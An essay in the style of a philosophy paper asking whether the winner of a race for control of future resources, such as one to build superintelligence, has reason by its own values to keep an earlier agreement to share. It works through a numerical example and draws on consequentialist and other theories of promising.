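# Whether a Winning Value System Has Reason to Keep an Agreement to Share the Future

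## The agreement, the winner and what counts as a reason

Groups with different aims often compete for resources that only one of them may end up controlling. Before anyone knows the outcome, they can agree that whoever wins will give the others a fixed share. Economists treat such agreements as a form of insurance, and political scientists study them as bargains that could replace wars. The difficulty is that the winner could keep everything, and there may be nobody able to enforce the agreement. Ethicists have long asked whether breaking such a promise would be wrong. A narrower question is whether the winner has any reason, judged by its own values, to keep it.

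The parties to such an agreement are value systems, meaning sets of aims or moral principles together with the people, institutions or machines that act on them. The winner is the value system that comes to control the resources, and the losers are the other parties. A winner reneges if it keeps for itself what it promised the losers.

Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, a machine powerful enough to let its owner impose one set of values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most habitats. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, a race with even odds is worth 50 to each side. But the ecologists may care more about large animals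 and the variety of species than about the number of termites. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this arrangement at 60, in which case both would prefer a guaranteed compromise to the race.

States can be in the same position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society might prepare for very rapid AI progress, gives the example of a deal between the United States and China. Whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could sign because a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. The paper then says, in a single sentence, that the winner will no longer have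 an incentive to share after superintelligence arrives. That claim needs more discussion, because a winner's incentives depend on what the winner values and on what else its conduct affects.

### A worked example

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to win control of 10,000 units of resources. If they race for them, the race destroys 2,000 units, the winner ends up with about 8,000 and the loser with 1. If they agree to share, there is no race, and each promises the other 5,000. Later, one of them becomes able to take all 10,000. The figures adapt an example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the original, the race destroys nothing, so the winner gets the full 10,000.

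How much these outcomes are worth depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, every unit is worth the same, while on a diminishing view, each further unit is worth less than the one before. The example uses the base-10 logarithm of the number of units for the diminishing view, so 10 units are worth 1, 100 are worth 2 and 1,000 are worth 3.

| Outcome for one party | Diminishing view | Linear view |
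|---|---|---|
| Race (even chance of 8,000 or 1) | 1.95 in expectation | about 4,000 in expectation |
| Agreed share (5,000) | 3.70 | 5,000 |
| Taking everything (10,000) | 4.00 | 10,000 |

For a party with a diminishing view, the agreement is much better than racing. Winning the race is worth 3.90 to it and losing is worth 0, which averages to 1.95. A guaranteed 89 units would be worth the same, and the agreement offers 5,000. Little of this gain comes from avoiding the waste of racing. In Forethought's original version, where racing wastes nothing, the gamble is still worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units.

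A party with a linear view gains nothing from the removal of risk. If racing destroyed nothing, an even chance of 10,000 would be worth 5,000 to it, the same as the agreement offers. Tomasik makes the same point with two imaginary machines, one whose only goal is paperclips and one whose only goal is staples. If the first has twice the power of the second, both are indifferent between a certain two-to-one split and a gamble at two-to-one odds. In the worked example, a linear party signs only because racing would destroy 2,000 units. Its expected share of that loss is half, which lowers the value of racing to 4,000.

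The waste of fighting can be enough on its own to make an agreement better for both sides. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed this with two states that can either divide $100 by agreement or fight for it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. This holds even if neither state dislikes risk. If they do dislike it, the range tends to widen, and some range would remain even if fighting were free.

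An even split also won't satisfy every party. Tomasik describes an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. In A's place, that agent would value the race at 32 million (half of 8,000 squared) and a certain 5,000 at 25 million, so it would race despite the destruction. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

The example treats all units as alike, but linear parties could still gain by trading different kinds of resources. The paperclip maker needs planets with iron, and a rival that wants to run blissful simulations needs stars for energy, so they could swap. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expresses doubt that such swaps would achieve much if each party's best use of resources is highly particular. For example, two groups that want the universe filled with worship of different gods have little to offer each other. The prospects for a deal are far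 better when one side is easy to satisfy. People with ordinary hopes for a good society might be content with the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, took all the other reachable galaxies.

### Why the agreement comes early or not at all

So far A and B have had equal chances. As the odds become lopsided, the gains from an agreement shrink, at least for parties with diminishing views. Forethought measures this by asking how many guaranteed units each side would need before it gave up the gamble, and subtracting both amounts from the total. If p is one side's chance of winning, and racing is free, what remains is

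10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

At even odds, each side needs only 100 units to accept a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 879 at 99%. A deal is still possible at 99%, but the favourite will insist on about 91% of the total.

Once the units lost in the race are counted, the surplus falls towards 2,000 rather than zero as the odds become more uneven, because peace saves 2,000 units. Between two linear parties the surplus is about 2,000 at any odds, because those units are all they can gain from an agreement. The odds do affect how they would divide the total. A linear favourite will accept an even split only until its chance of winning reaches about 62%, after which the race is worth more than 5,000 units to it. A favourite with a diminishing view will accept an even split up to about 95%.

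Forethought shows that a party already behind loses on average by waiting for the odds to swing back. First, if both sides share the same evidence and reason well, today's estimate of p is also their best forecast of tomorrow's, because they would already have accounted for any foreseeable drift. Second, the surplus plotted against p is a curve that bends downwards, so a move away from even odds lowers the surplus more than an equal move towards them raises it. Suppose one side now has a 90% chance, and tomorrow's news is equally likely to change that to 81% or 99%. Today's surplus is 6,016. Tomorrow's will be about 8,256 or 879, which averages to under 4,600.

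The leader may still want to hold out, because delay improves its bargaining position. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share of today's surplus, and both can then be better off settling at once.

Economists call the underlying principle the Hirshleifer effect. As Hatchondo (2005) puts it in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, nobody can insure against an event that is no longer uncertain. The standard model has two people, a single good and two possible states of the world. The two people share the risk if they can trade before they learn which state they are in, but if they learn first, they don't trade, because the lucky one has nothing to gain. Hatchondo also cites a survey of families with a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed turned down a free genetic test. One of their reasons was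 the fear of losing health insurance.

### Before and after the outcome

A judgement is ex ante if it is made before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post if it is made afterwards. Ex ante, A and B both rank the kept agreement above the race on either scale of value. Ex post, the winner compares 5,000 units with 10,000, and 10,000 is better on either scale. The winner's values need not have changed, because the same interest in resources that made a certain 5,000 attractive makes a certain 10,000 more attractive.

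Regret of this kind does not show that signing was a mistake. A homeowner whose house never burns down gets nothing back for the premiums but was still right to insure. Forethought similarly distinguishes a party that misjudged the terms when it signed from one that merely dislikes the outcome. Agreements can include clauses that void them in the first case. But unlike the homeowner, who pays before knowing whether the house will burn, the winner of a sharing agreement must give up resources after it knows it has won and while it still controls them. Among great powers, no higher authority can enforce the agreement, and whatever enforcement mechanisms the parties built may not survive the victory.

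Both parties can foresee this. Fearon calls it a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot reach a bargain they both prefer because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege. In the worked example, suppose the agreement prevents the race but the winner, whoever it is, then takes everything and leaves the loser 1 unit. For a party with a diminishing view, that prospect is worth 2.00 ex ante, compared with 1.95 for racing and 3.70 for a kept agreement, so nearly all the gain from signing depends on expecting the winner to share. For a linear party, the broken agreement is worth about 5,000 ex ante, the same as the kept one, because its gain comes from avoiding the race.

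Whether the winner would share still matters to linear parties. If A expects B to take everything after winning, A is again competing for the whole stock and has a motive to race. Peace therefore depends on each side believing that the other would share.

The temptation may also grow over time. Forethought's essay on compromise suggests that very rich people, having satisfied their other preferences, turn to those with the most slowly diminishing returns. A party could therefore sign when it places less and less value on each extra resource, then win and find that it values resources almost linearly. Keeping the agreement would then mean giving up far more, by its own later reckoning, than it had in mind when it signed.

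### Reasons by the winner's own lights

Suppose that A has won and B asks for its 5,000 units. B might argue that fairness requires A to hand them over, whatever A cares about. Or B might argue that handing them over would serve something A already values, such as A's own standard of honesty. If B is right about A's values, the appeal to honesty gives A a reason by its own lights, meaning a reason that follows from the winner's values rather than those of the losers or an onlooker.

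Philosophers disagree about whether there are reasons of any other kind. The best-known denial is the Humean theory of reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) sets out. On this theory, someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire she has, and that desire is the source of the reason. Externalists reply that at least some reasons do not depend on motivation in this way. Bernard Williams, whose work shaped the modern debate, held that reasons do depend on desire. *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) explains that, on his view, the requirements of justice give me a reason to act only if I happen to want to be just. He thought the same of prudence, so I have reason to weigh the distant future as heavily as the near future only if I am disposed to do so.

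Behind the dispute lies a conflict between three claims, each of which many people find plausible. Here they are as they apply to a promise:

- Reneging is wrong for any winner, whatever it wants.
- If an act is wrong for someone, there is a reason for that agent not to do it.
- An agent has a reason only if acting on it would serve some desire of that agent.

The three claims cannot all be true of a winner with no desire that keeping the agreement would serve. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Philippa Foot, is to reject the link between wrongness and reasons, so that the winner acts wrongly but has no reason to do otherwise. Relativists say that what is wrong varies with the agent. Many philosophers reject the third claim because they want to say that even a monster had reason not to do what he did.

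The narrower question, whether the winner has a reason by its own lights, can be addressed without settling the broader one. Such a reason rests on premises the winner already accepts, so it can move a winner that ignores every other appeal. The reason need not be selfish. A value system devoted to honesty or to the general good has moral reasons by its own lights, and those may be its strongest. A winner may also have reasons it has overlooked. Williams asked what an agent would be moved to do after deliberating faultlessly from its existing motivations, and a winner in a hurry may not have deliberated that way.

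Philosophers disagree about how far such deliberation could change a winner's desires. Michael Smith argued that all agents, given full information and time to resolve the conflicts among their desires, would end up wanting the same things. If so, the winner would eventually have the same reasons as everyone else. Richard Joyce replied that where an agent ends up depends on the desires it started with. Joyce's position is the safer assumption for a loser waiting for its share, since it does not rely on the winner's desires changing.

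Someone judging whether a particular winner has reason to keep a particular agreement can therefore ask several questions. How much would the winner lose, by its own values, if it kept the agreement? Does the promise itself bind the winner, or do its values deny the losers any claim? Can anyone still reward or punish the winner? Did the others trust it only because it had a settled policy of keeping its agreements? What would the best general rules require of it, and has it learned anything since the agreement that releases it? They can then check their answers against the record of people and states that have won comparable contests.

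## What keeping the agreement costs a winner that judges by results

Act consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and act utilitarianism is the version that measures results by wellbeing. Suppose A holds a view of this kind and has won control of all 10,000 units. A promised B 5,000 of them, but nobody can force A to hand them over.

Ord (2015) says in a footnote to *Moral Trade* that most forms of consequentialism imply it would be wrong for a consequentialist to complete their side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not harm their reputation. The paper is about deals between people with different moral views, such as a vegetarian who gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in exchange for a friend giving up meat. Ord thinks consequentialists should like these deals because they usually don't care who brings about a good result.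 But someone with a rigid rule against breaking promises is easier to deal with than a consequentialist, since others can see that she will follow through.

### The winner's ledger

*Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) explains that act consequentialists trace the obligation to keep a promise to the expectations the promise creates. A should keep its promise if, and only if, meeting B's expectations leads to better results than disappointing them. *A plethora of promises* (Cholbi 2013) describes the effects of a breach on this account. In the short term, B goes without something it wanted and may be distressed. In the long term, others trust A less, especially B, and people who trust less cooperate less.

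B may also have relied on the promise. If A promises B a lift to the airport, B won't book a taxi, and will miss the flight if A doesn't turn up. A party to the sharing agreement might have planned around its 5,000 units and neglected other ways of providing for itself. The winner has to count the hardship that breaking the agreement would then cause.

However, the calculation leaves out the largest thing B gave up, its own chance of winning everything. B lost that chance when it stopped racing, and nothing A does now can restore it, so a winner that compares only future results will ignore it. Such a winner will also ignore the peace of mind that the agreement gave B. Narveson's *Promising, Expecting, and Utility* (1971) defends the utilitarian account of promising, and counts among a promise's benefits that the other person can look forward to the act and plan on it. B enjoyed that benefit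 for as long as the contest was open, and a later breach cannot take it back.

Each breach may also weaken the general practice of promising. How much this matters after a final victory depends on who still relies on promises. The people on the winning side will still make them to one another. After watching A break a large promise, they may trust each other less, or they may treat the breach as a special case because none of them will ever again promise half of everything to a rival.

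If A keeps the agreement, it gives up whatever it could have done with the resources it shares. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, gives a well-known example of how such a gain can outweigh the reasons to keep a promise. He promises a man dying on a desert island that he will give the man's gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. After his rescue, he gives it to a hospital that needs an X-ray machine. Nobody else knew about the promise, so breaking it does not weaken anyone's confidence in promises, and Smart thinks it would be heartless to say he had acted wrongly. A's case for breaking its agreement is weaker in this respect, because B is alive and knows exactly what A promised. But A also has far more to gain than a hoard of gold.

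### Working out the balance

If A's view is linear, A gives up 5,000 units by keeping the agreement, which is half of everything it could achieve. Suppose A is a total utilitarian that would turn each unit into happy lives. Keeping the agreement would then be better by A's standards only if the harm of reneging outweighed the wellbeing of all the lives that half of the resources could support. The losers' disappointment is very unlikely to be that bad, even if they are many and bitter.

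If A values each additional unit less than the last, it loses much less by keeping the agreement. Going from 10,000 units to 5,000 lowers the value of A's holdings from 4.00 to 3.70, while the value of B's holdings rises from 0 to 3.70. If A also cares about B's welfare as much as its own, an even split is worth 7.40 to A, and taking everything is worth 4.00. A would then share equally even without an agreement.

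Most winners will care about the losers less than that. Suppose A gives B's welfare a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Keeping the agreement is then worth 4.07 to A and handing over nothing is worth 4.00, but A does best by handing over only part of what it owes, about 909 units, which is worth 4.25. Disappointment at the shortfall might raise that amount somewhat, but it would still depend mainly on how much A cares about B and little on the number written in the agreement.

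The same standard can require A to sign the agreement. Cholbi argues that if utilitarians ground promises in the value of assurance, they must accept a wide duty to make promises, because assurance so often does good. In his example, a couple who would be happier married would be obliged to promise to marry each other. Signing prevents the waste of a race, so a linear act consequentialist ought to sign if B will believe the promise, and ought to renege if it wins. This is consistent, because signing the agreement and keeping it are separate acts with separate results.

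### Half, a hundredth or a millionth

A winner loses less by keeping a smaller promise. Let R be the total stock and s the promised share, and suppose for now that A doesn't care what B does with its units. A linear winner then loses sR by keeping the agreement, and a winner with the logarithmic view loses −log₁₀(1 − s).

| Promised share of 10,000 units | Cost on the linear view | Cost on the diminishing view |
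|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0044 |
| One millionth | 0.01 | 0.0000004 |

These losses are easier to compare as fractions of the difference in value between total defeat and total victory. By giving up half the stock, the linear winner loses half of that difference, while the winner with diminishing returns loses about 7.5% of it. If they give up 1% of the stock, they lose about 1% and 0.1% respectively.

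R does not appear in the formula for the diminishing view, so if the stock were a million times larger, a winner with that view would lose exactly as much by giving away 1% as it does now. A linear winner would lose a million times more. But the losers' disappointment need not grow with the stock. Suppose that disappointing B does as much harm, on A's linear view, as destroying 200 units. A would then keep a promise to give away 1% of a stock of 10,000 units, because it would lose only 100 units. If the stock were 10 billion units, A would break a promise to give away even one millionth of it, because it would lose 10,000 units.

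Having to give up only a little is also not a reason to keep the agreement. Liberman imagines two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, on a plane stuck on the tarmac. Brendan gets Alyssa to promise to write a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she did, one more review won't affect the airline's rating, and writing it would take her a few slightly unpleasant minutes. Liberman thinks Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it. Act consequentialism cannot explain such an obligation, because the review would do no good and would waste a few minutes of her time. A winner that owes one millionth, and whose losers will neither suffer nor complain, is in the same position as Alyssa.

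Small shares are still worth having for parties that value each additional unit less than the last. If the winner keeps a promise of 1%, it has 9,900 units and the loser has 100. Before the parties know who will win, that promise is worth 3.00 on average, compared with 1.95 for racing and 3.70 for an even split, so it secures about 60% of the possible gain over racing. With a stock of 10 billion units, a promise of one millionth would secure about 43% of the possible gain.

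Promises to share a small amount are the easiest to keep, but they do less to keep the peace because they leave more of the original motive to fight. After an even split, the winner is no better off than the loser, so neither party has much reason to race. Under a 1% agreement, winning is still worth 9,800 more units than losing. On the diminishing view, the difference is 2.00, half of what it would be with no sharing.

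### Why ordinary promises are safer

Utilitarians have long said that their view supports keeping nearly all everyday promises. Liberman quotes Henry Sidgwick, who held that people's ability to rely on each other is so important that, in ordinary cases of definite promises, "there is scarcely any advantage that can counterbalance the harm" of breaking them. Peter Singer asked for less, holding it enough that people habitually keep promises unless breaking one would clearly do more good, after allowing for the expectations the promise raised and the value of the practice.

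Both defences assume that people will go on needing one another and that a single breach gains little compared with the damage it does to trust. Neither assumption holds for a winner that controls everything and would gain half of it by breaking the agreement. Sidgwick allowed exceptions in unusual cases, and this would be one. Singer's proviso about clearly doing more good describes a linear winner's situation almost exactly.

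The part of the utilitarian defence that rests on human error holds up better. People are biased judges of whether they should be let off their own promises. Liberman cites P. S. Atiyah's argument that when nobody can be sure what would be best, a rule of keeping promises becomes almost conclusive even for a utilitarian. A might be wrong that its victory is final, or wrong about what it could achieve with another 5,000 units. Smart makes a related point about tyrants who commit atrocities for the sake of a utopia. He thinks that they mistake probabilities for certainties, and that large-scale predictions about the future are impossible.

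This kind of doubt should make a winner hesitate, but only extreme doubt would change a linear winner's decision. If A thinks it has only a one in ten chance of using the extra units well, and would otherwise waste them, taking them is still worth 500 units in expectation. If A had promised 1%, the same doubt would reduce the expected gain to 10 units, which ordinary harms could outweigh.

An act utilitarian might still condemn a winner that reneges, but this wouldn't show that they think it acted wrongly. Smart discusses a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to keep their homes at 50°F to save fuel. If he can secretly heat his home to 70°F and almost everyone else is complying, an act utilitarian has to say that he should. They also have to say that his neighbours should condemn and punish him if they find out, because blaming an act can do good even when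 the act itself did good. Utilitarian onlookers could therefore denounce A for keeping the resources, to discourage others from doing the same, while believing that A did what their theory required.

### When both sides know how the other decides

So far B has believed A's promise. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that promises would be useless among people who all knew each other to be rational act utilitarians. Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows for an everyday promise:

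1. A will keep the promise only if keeping it has the best results.
2. Keeping it has the best results only if B expects it, because its value lies partly in meeting B's expectation.
3. B will expect it only if B has reason to believe that A will do it.
4. B knows how A decides, so to find out what A will do, B must already know what B itself expects.

The reasoning is circular, and A's saying "I promise" does not change that, because B learns nothing from the words that it could not have worked out without them.

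According to David Lewis's summary of his 1972 reply to Hodgson, listed on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the premises he gave them. Real people know more, including how others have behaved before. Smart draws on Lewis's work to explain how such knowledge helps. Two parachutists who land separately in enemy country, with no agreed meeting place, will both head for the bridge if it is the only landmark on the map. An act utilitarian can treat that tendency as a fact about people and use it in planning. Singer's appeal to habit is similar, since a known habit of keeping promises gives B a reason to expect the promise to be kept.

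Piper objects that these replies are circular, because people who had only ever followed the principle of utility would never have had a reason to set the first precedent. John Rawls suggested that a society of such people could remember the habit of promising from an earlier, less utilitarian society, but Piper is not convinced. Her objection has some force against a society of pure utilitarians with no past, but it matters less for actual rivals, who have centuries of treaties and contracts behind them.

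The sharing agreement has a more basic problem, which neither precedent nor habit can fix. In Piper's example, two people who have agreed to play tennis both do best by going to the courts if each expects the other to go, and by staying home if each expects the other to stay home. A precedent can settle which of these they do. But if A is a linear winner that owes B 5,000 units, A does best by reneging whether or not B expects to receive them, unless disappointing B would do more than 5,000 units' worth of harm. B can predict this without a precedent. If A promised only 100 units and a breach would do 200 units' worth of harm, B's expectation could give A enough reason to keep the promise, and B would have reason to believe it. Rivals who know each other to be act consequentialists can therefore make credible promises of small shares but not of large ones.

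If A and B cannot credibly agree to share, they will race, and both will do worse on average than if they had shared. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, thinks that losses like this reveal a fault in act utilitarianism. People's beliefs about what they ought to do partly determine what they will do, and so help determine which options others have. Agents who framed their choices differently could, as a group, reach better outcomes than strict act utilitarians can. This gives A and B a good reason, before the contest, to want to be a different kind of agent, but it does not change the calculation for an act consequentialist that has already won.

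### Adding to what the winner values

One way to repair the theory is to count promise-keeping among the results. Liberman reports Philip Pettit's proposal that the consequences of an act should include goods that are part of the act itself. He suggests in passing that keeping a promise could be one of these goods, valuable for its own sake. A would then lose something of value by breaking the agreement, even if B never noticed, and could weigh that loss against the 5,000 units.

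Peter Railton objects that treating promise-keeping as a basic good changes the structure of consequentialism. In his view, a consequentialist explains what is morally right in terms of non-moral goods, such as pleasure or friendship. He thinks keeping a promise is good only because it expresses moral qualities such as integrity or loyalty, so it cannot be one of the basic goods. Liberman mentions that consequentialists could answer by denying that their theory needs this structure, or by looking for non-moral goods behind promise-keeping, such as trust between strangers. The dispute matters less for B than for the theory, because if A really does value keeping its word, it has a reason by its own values to do so, whether or not philosophers would still call it a consequentialist.

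The weight A gives to this good matters more to B. If a kept promise is worth 1,000 units to A, A will hand over 1% of the stock but not half. If the stock were 10 billion units, A wouldn't hand over even 1%. To protect large promises, the weight would have to grow with the amount promised.

Pettit also holds that consequentialists promote values, meaning they try to bring about as much of them as possible, by any means and in anyone's conduct. By that standard, a winner that promotes promise-keeping would do well if it broke its promise to B and spent the 5,000 units on building a society whose members make and keep millions of promises to each other.

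Michael Smith's version of consequentialism rules out this move. His theory is agent-relative, meaning that the same outcome can be valuable relative to one agent and not another. As Liberman describes it, it is valuable relative to A that A itself meets the reasonable expectations it has knowingly created, so promises that other people keep do not make up for A's breach. Many philosophers reply that such a theory has given up the impartiality that made it consequentialist, and Brad Hooker complains that theories with so much built into them explain very little.

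Smith's approach also leaves a reluctant winner two ways to argue that it need not keep the agreement. First, the expectations have to be reasonable. If B knew that A decides everything by results and that nobody could enforce the agreement, A can say that B should not have expected the money. Second, once value is relative to agents, a winner may hold that only its own welfare is valuable relative to itself, in which case B's disappointment doesn't count.

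A less theoretical repair relies on goods that both the winner and the losers want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses goods that many people value for moral reasons, such as relieving poverty in distant countries. If B would spend some of its share on things A also values, A loses less by sharing. Let v be the value to A of a unit held by B, as a fraction of the value to A of a unit it holds itself. A linear winner that shares half of 10,000 units then loses the equivalent of 5,000 × (1 − v) units. At v = 0.9 the loss is only 500 units, but A still gains by reneging whenever v is below 1.

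Forethought's own model suggests that a sole winner may do very little for shared goods. Each person in the model wants some basic goods, cares a lot about private projects such as simulations of themselves, and cares a tiny amount about a good that everyone values. Ten billion people who divide $100 trillion equally and coordinate spend $99 trillion on the shared good, because everyone else matches each dollar that one person contributes. A single person with the same preferences and all the money, like a sole winner, has no one to match contributions, and so spends $400 on basic goods, the rest on private projects, and nothing on the shared good.

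The result is different if the winner's private wants are the ones with diminishing returns. Suppose that A values its private holdings on the logarithmic scale and that each unit anyone spends on the shared good is worth 0.001 to it. A would keep about 434 units for itself and spend the other 9,566 on the shared good. If B would spend its 5,000 units on the same good, and just as efficiently, A loses nothing by handing them over. Even slight disappointment for B would then make handing over the full share the better choice. But A has to be confident about B's plans, because if B would spend half of its share on something A does not care about, A loses 2.5 by handing the share over. That is more than the difference to A between owning 10,000 units privately and owning 100.

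## Whether the promise itself binds the winner

Many people think that someone who has made a promise owes it to the other person to keep it, even if breaking it would do slightly more good. If A agrees, it has a reason under its own values to hand over B's 5,000 units. Whether that reason still holds after A wins depends on why A thinks promises bind. A might think the obligation comes from a useful social practice, from the assurance it gave B, or from a right that B acquired when A signed.

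### A practice with nobody left to sustain it

Hume's *Of the obligation of promises* (1740) describes two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but whoever helps first can't count on getting help back, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Hume thought people solved this problem by inventing a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they don't keep their word. Self-interest is therefore the first obligation to keep a promise. Moral feeling comes later, as people see how useful the practice is and as teachers and politicians encourage it.

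The penalty matters little to a winner that no longer needs anyone's trust. Liberman (2020) gives the example of a traveller who cons the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to pay them back and disappears. A winner is in much the same position, except that it now controls the people it made the promise to. The moral feeling may last longer, since A's people grew up disapproving of broken promises and won't immediately stop. But if Hume is right that the feeling developed because promising was useful, it may fade for promises to rivals, which A no longer needs.

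John Rawls's version holds up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that he based the obligation on fairness, which requires anyone who has willingly taken the benefits of a just institution to do their part under its rules. A took such a benefit before winning, when B believed its promise and stopped racing, and winning doesn't cancel the obligation.

On Rawls's version, however, a promise-breaker wrongs people by exploiting a practice they all uphold, so they should all have an equal right to complain and to forgive, as Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*. After a final victory, most of the people still upholding the practice may be on A's side, and they might readily forgive a breach that benefits them. Yet most people would say that only B can forgive A for breaking a promise to B.

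Both versions also need an existing practice. Liberman describes T. M. Scanlon's counterexample, in which two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river. Each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they manage to promise an exchange although they share no convention of promising. Rival states don't face this difficulty because they have long experience of treaties, but it would be more serious for parties that had never dealt with each other.

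### An assurance that the loser acted on

Scanlon thought the wrong in breaking a promise was closely related to the wrong in misleading people. His Principle F holds that A must do what it said it would, unless B agrees to let it off or A has some special justification, if all of the following are true:

1. A has voluntarily and deliberately led B to expect that A will do it unless B agrees otherwise.
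2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A is trying to give B that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and this intention.

A sharing agreement between parties that believe each other meets all six conditions of Principle F, and none of those conditions depends on who turns out to be stronger. A also can't escape the obligation by announcing that it has changed its mind. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of teaching notes, explains that Scanlon's other principles about misleading people sometimes let the speaker give a warning or pay compensation instead. Principle F requires the promised act itself. Once A has won, a warning would be no use to B, because B can't go back and race.

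Scanlon thought that breaking a promise could wrong the person it was made to even if that person had done nothing in reliance on it. In one of his examples, someone promises a man not to reveal his embarrassing secret. The man would have behaved the same way without the promise, but he wants the assurance, and breaking the promise would still wrong him. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker and holds that a breach wrongs the other party only if they suffer some loss.

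B easily meets Thomson's condition, since it gave up an even chance of getting about 8,000 units. An act consequentialist winner ignores that loss, but on a reliance theory the loss is the main reason A must keep the agreement.

The assurance theory is weaker when B never believed A. Scanlon discussed a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to repay a loan. Encarnacion objects in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (2024) that Scanlon's approach wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises.

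Rivals could easily be in this position. Suppose that inspectors can prevent a race but nobody can enforce the sharing afterwards. If B has a linear view, preventing the race is all it gains from signing anyway, so it might sign without believing A's promise to share. Under Principle F, A would then owe B nothing, and a winner whose reputation was bad enough that nobody believed its promise would have no obligation to keep it. This is a good reason to doubt that the obligation rests on B's expectation alone.

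Critics have also accused Scanlon of arguing in a circle. B expects A to share because it would be wrong for A not to, but it would be wrong only if B expects A to share. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace press this objection and propose that an existing practice of promising gives B its initial confidence. Principle F then explains why a breach wrongs B in particular. Van Roojen defends Scanlon by arguing that the six conditions only have to hold together, so none has to come first. The dispute makes little difference if A wins and B did trust it, because whatever first led B to expect A to share, B had that expectation when it stopped racing.

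### A right that the loser holds

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that people want, for its own sake, the authority to decide what others do, as well as information about what they will do. He denies that promises exist mainly to provide that information. If you promise me a lift home, I can require you to drive me. If you had only told me you planned to drive me, you might change your mind on finding that I'm in poor shape and the walk would do me good, but because you promised, the decision is mine.

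Owens supports this by comparing promises with predictions. Someone who predicts that he will join a protest march must be sincere, have reasonable grounds, and warn the organiser if he learns that he won't be there. He doesn't have to march unless he promised to. Owens argues that if promises served only to inform people, it would be hard to see why a promise should create a heavier duty than an equally confident prediction.

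Anyone judging a winner has reason to look at exactly what it said, because a government that announced that it expected, or even firmly intended, to share may owe the losers much less than one that promised to. On Owens's theory, people take on a promissory obligation only if they mean to, and they can avoid it by adding "but I'm not promising."

Joseph Raz and Seana Shiffrin also think that people have a power to bind themselves. Raz thinks this power is justified because it helps people shape their lives and cooperate, while Shiffrin thinks people need it to have good relationships on terms of equal respect. Shiffrin also criticises the common assumption that a promise binds only if the other party believes it. If she is right, B could sign with deep misgivings and still have a claim.

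Raz adds that a promise gives A both a reason to share and a reason not to act on most of the considerations against sharing. The fact that A could do more with the 5,000 units is probably one of those considerations, in which case A shouldn't weigh it. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, thinks Raz never argued convincingly for this claim, but finds the basis for an argument in Raz's late suggestion that promises exist to give people a moral assurance of performance.

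On all of these accounts, A's victory is irrelevant. B's right was always to a share of A's winnings, so it would be strange if A's winning ended that right. Only B can release A from the promise, though A can ask B to do so.

The theory works only if the winner believes in rights of this kind. Hume thought it absurd that someone could create an obligation just by willing it, and compared the idea to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into flesh. Owens accepts that the interest he describes makes sense only to people who already think in terms of rights and obligations. His theory therefore gives a winner that has never thought in those terms no reason to keep the agreement. But a winner that would have demanded its own share if B had won can't easily say that it never accepted such rights.

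### Who made the promise

A set of aims, such as utilitarianism, can't promise anything, because it can't intend to take on an obligation or tell anyone that it does. But governments, companies and movements with recognised leaders can make promises. Raz explicitly allows that institutions can have the power to bind themselves, though he thinks the value of this power needs a somewhat different explanation in their case. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, treats an agreement as a decision that the parties make together, and rejects the usual view that it is an exchange of promises.

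Loose movements are harder to bind by agreement. If one group of deep ecologists signs an agreement with the animal welfarists, other groups of deep ecologists may never have authorised it to sign for them. If one of those other groups won, it would share the signatories' aims but would have promised nothing. A careful rival would therefore want signatures from whoever might end up controlling the resources.

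The signatory may also be gone by the time the agreement has to be kept. Suppose A's government signs, then loses power, and a new government wins the contest. The new government never assured B of anything or gave up any of its own authority, and Owens thinks people lose authority over their own conduct through a promise only if they choose to give it up. On a strict reading of either theory, the new government starts with no obligation to keep the agreement.

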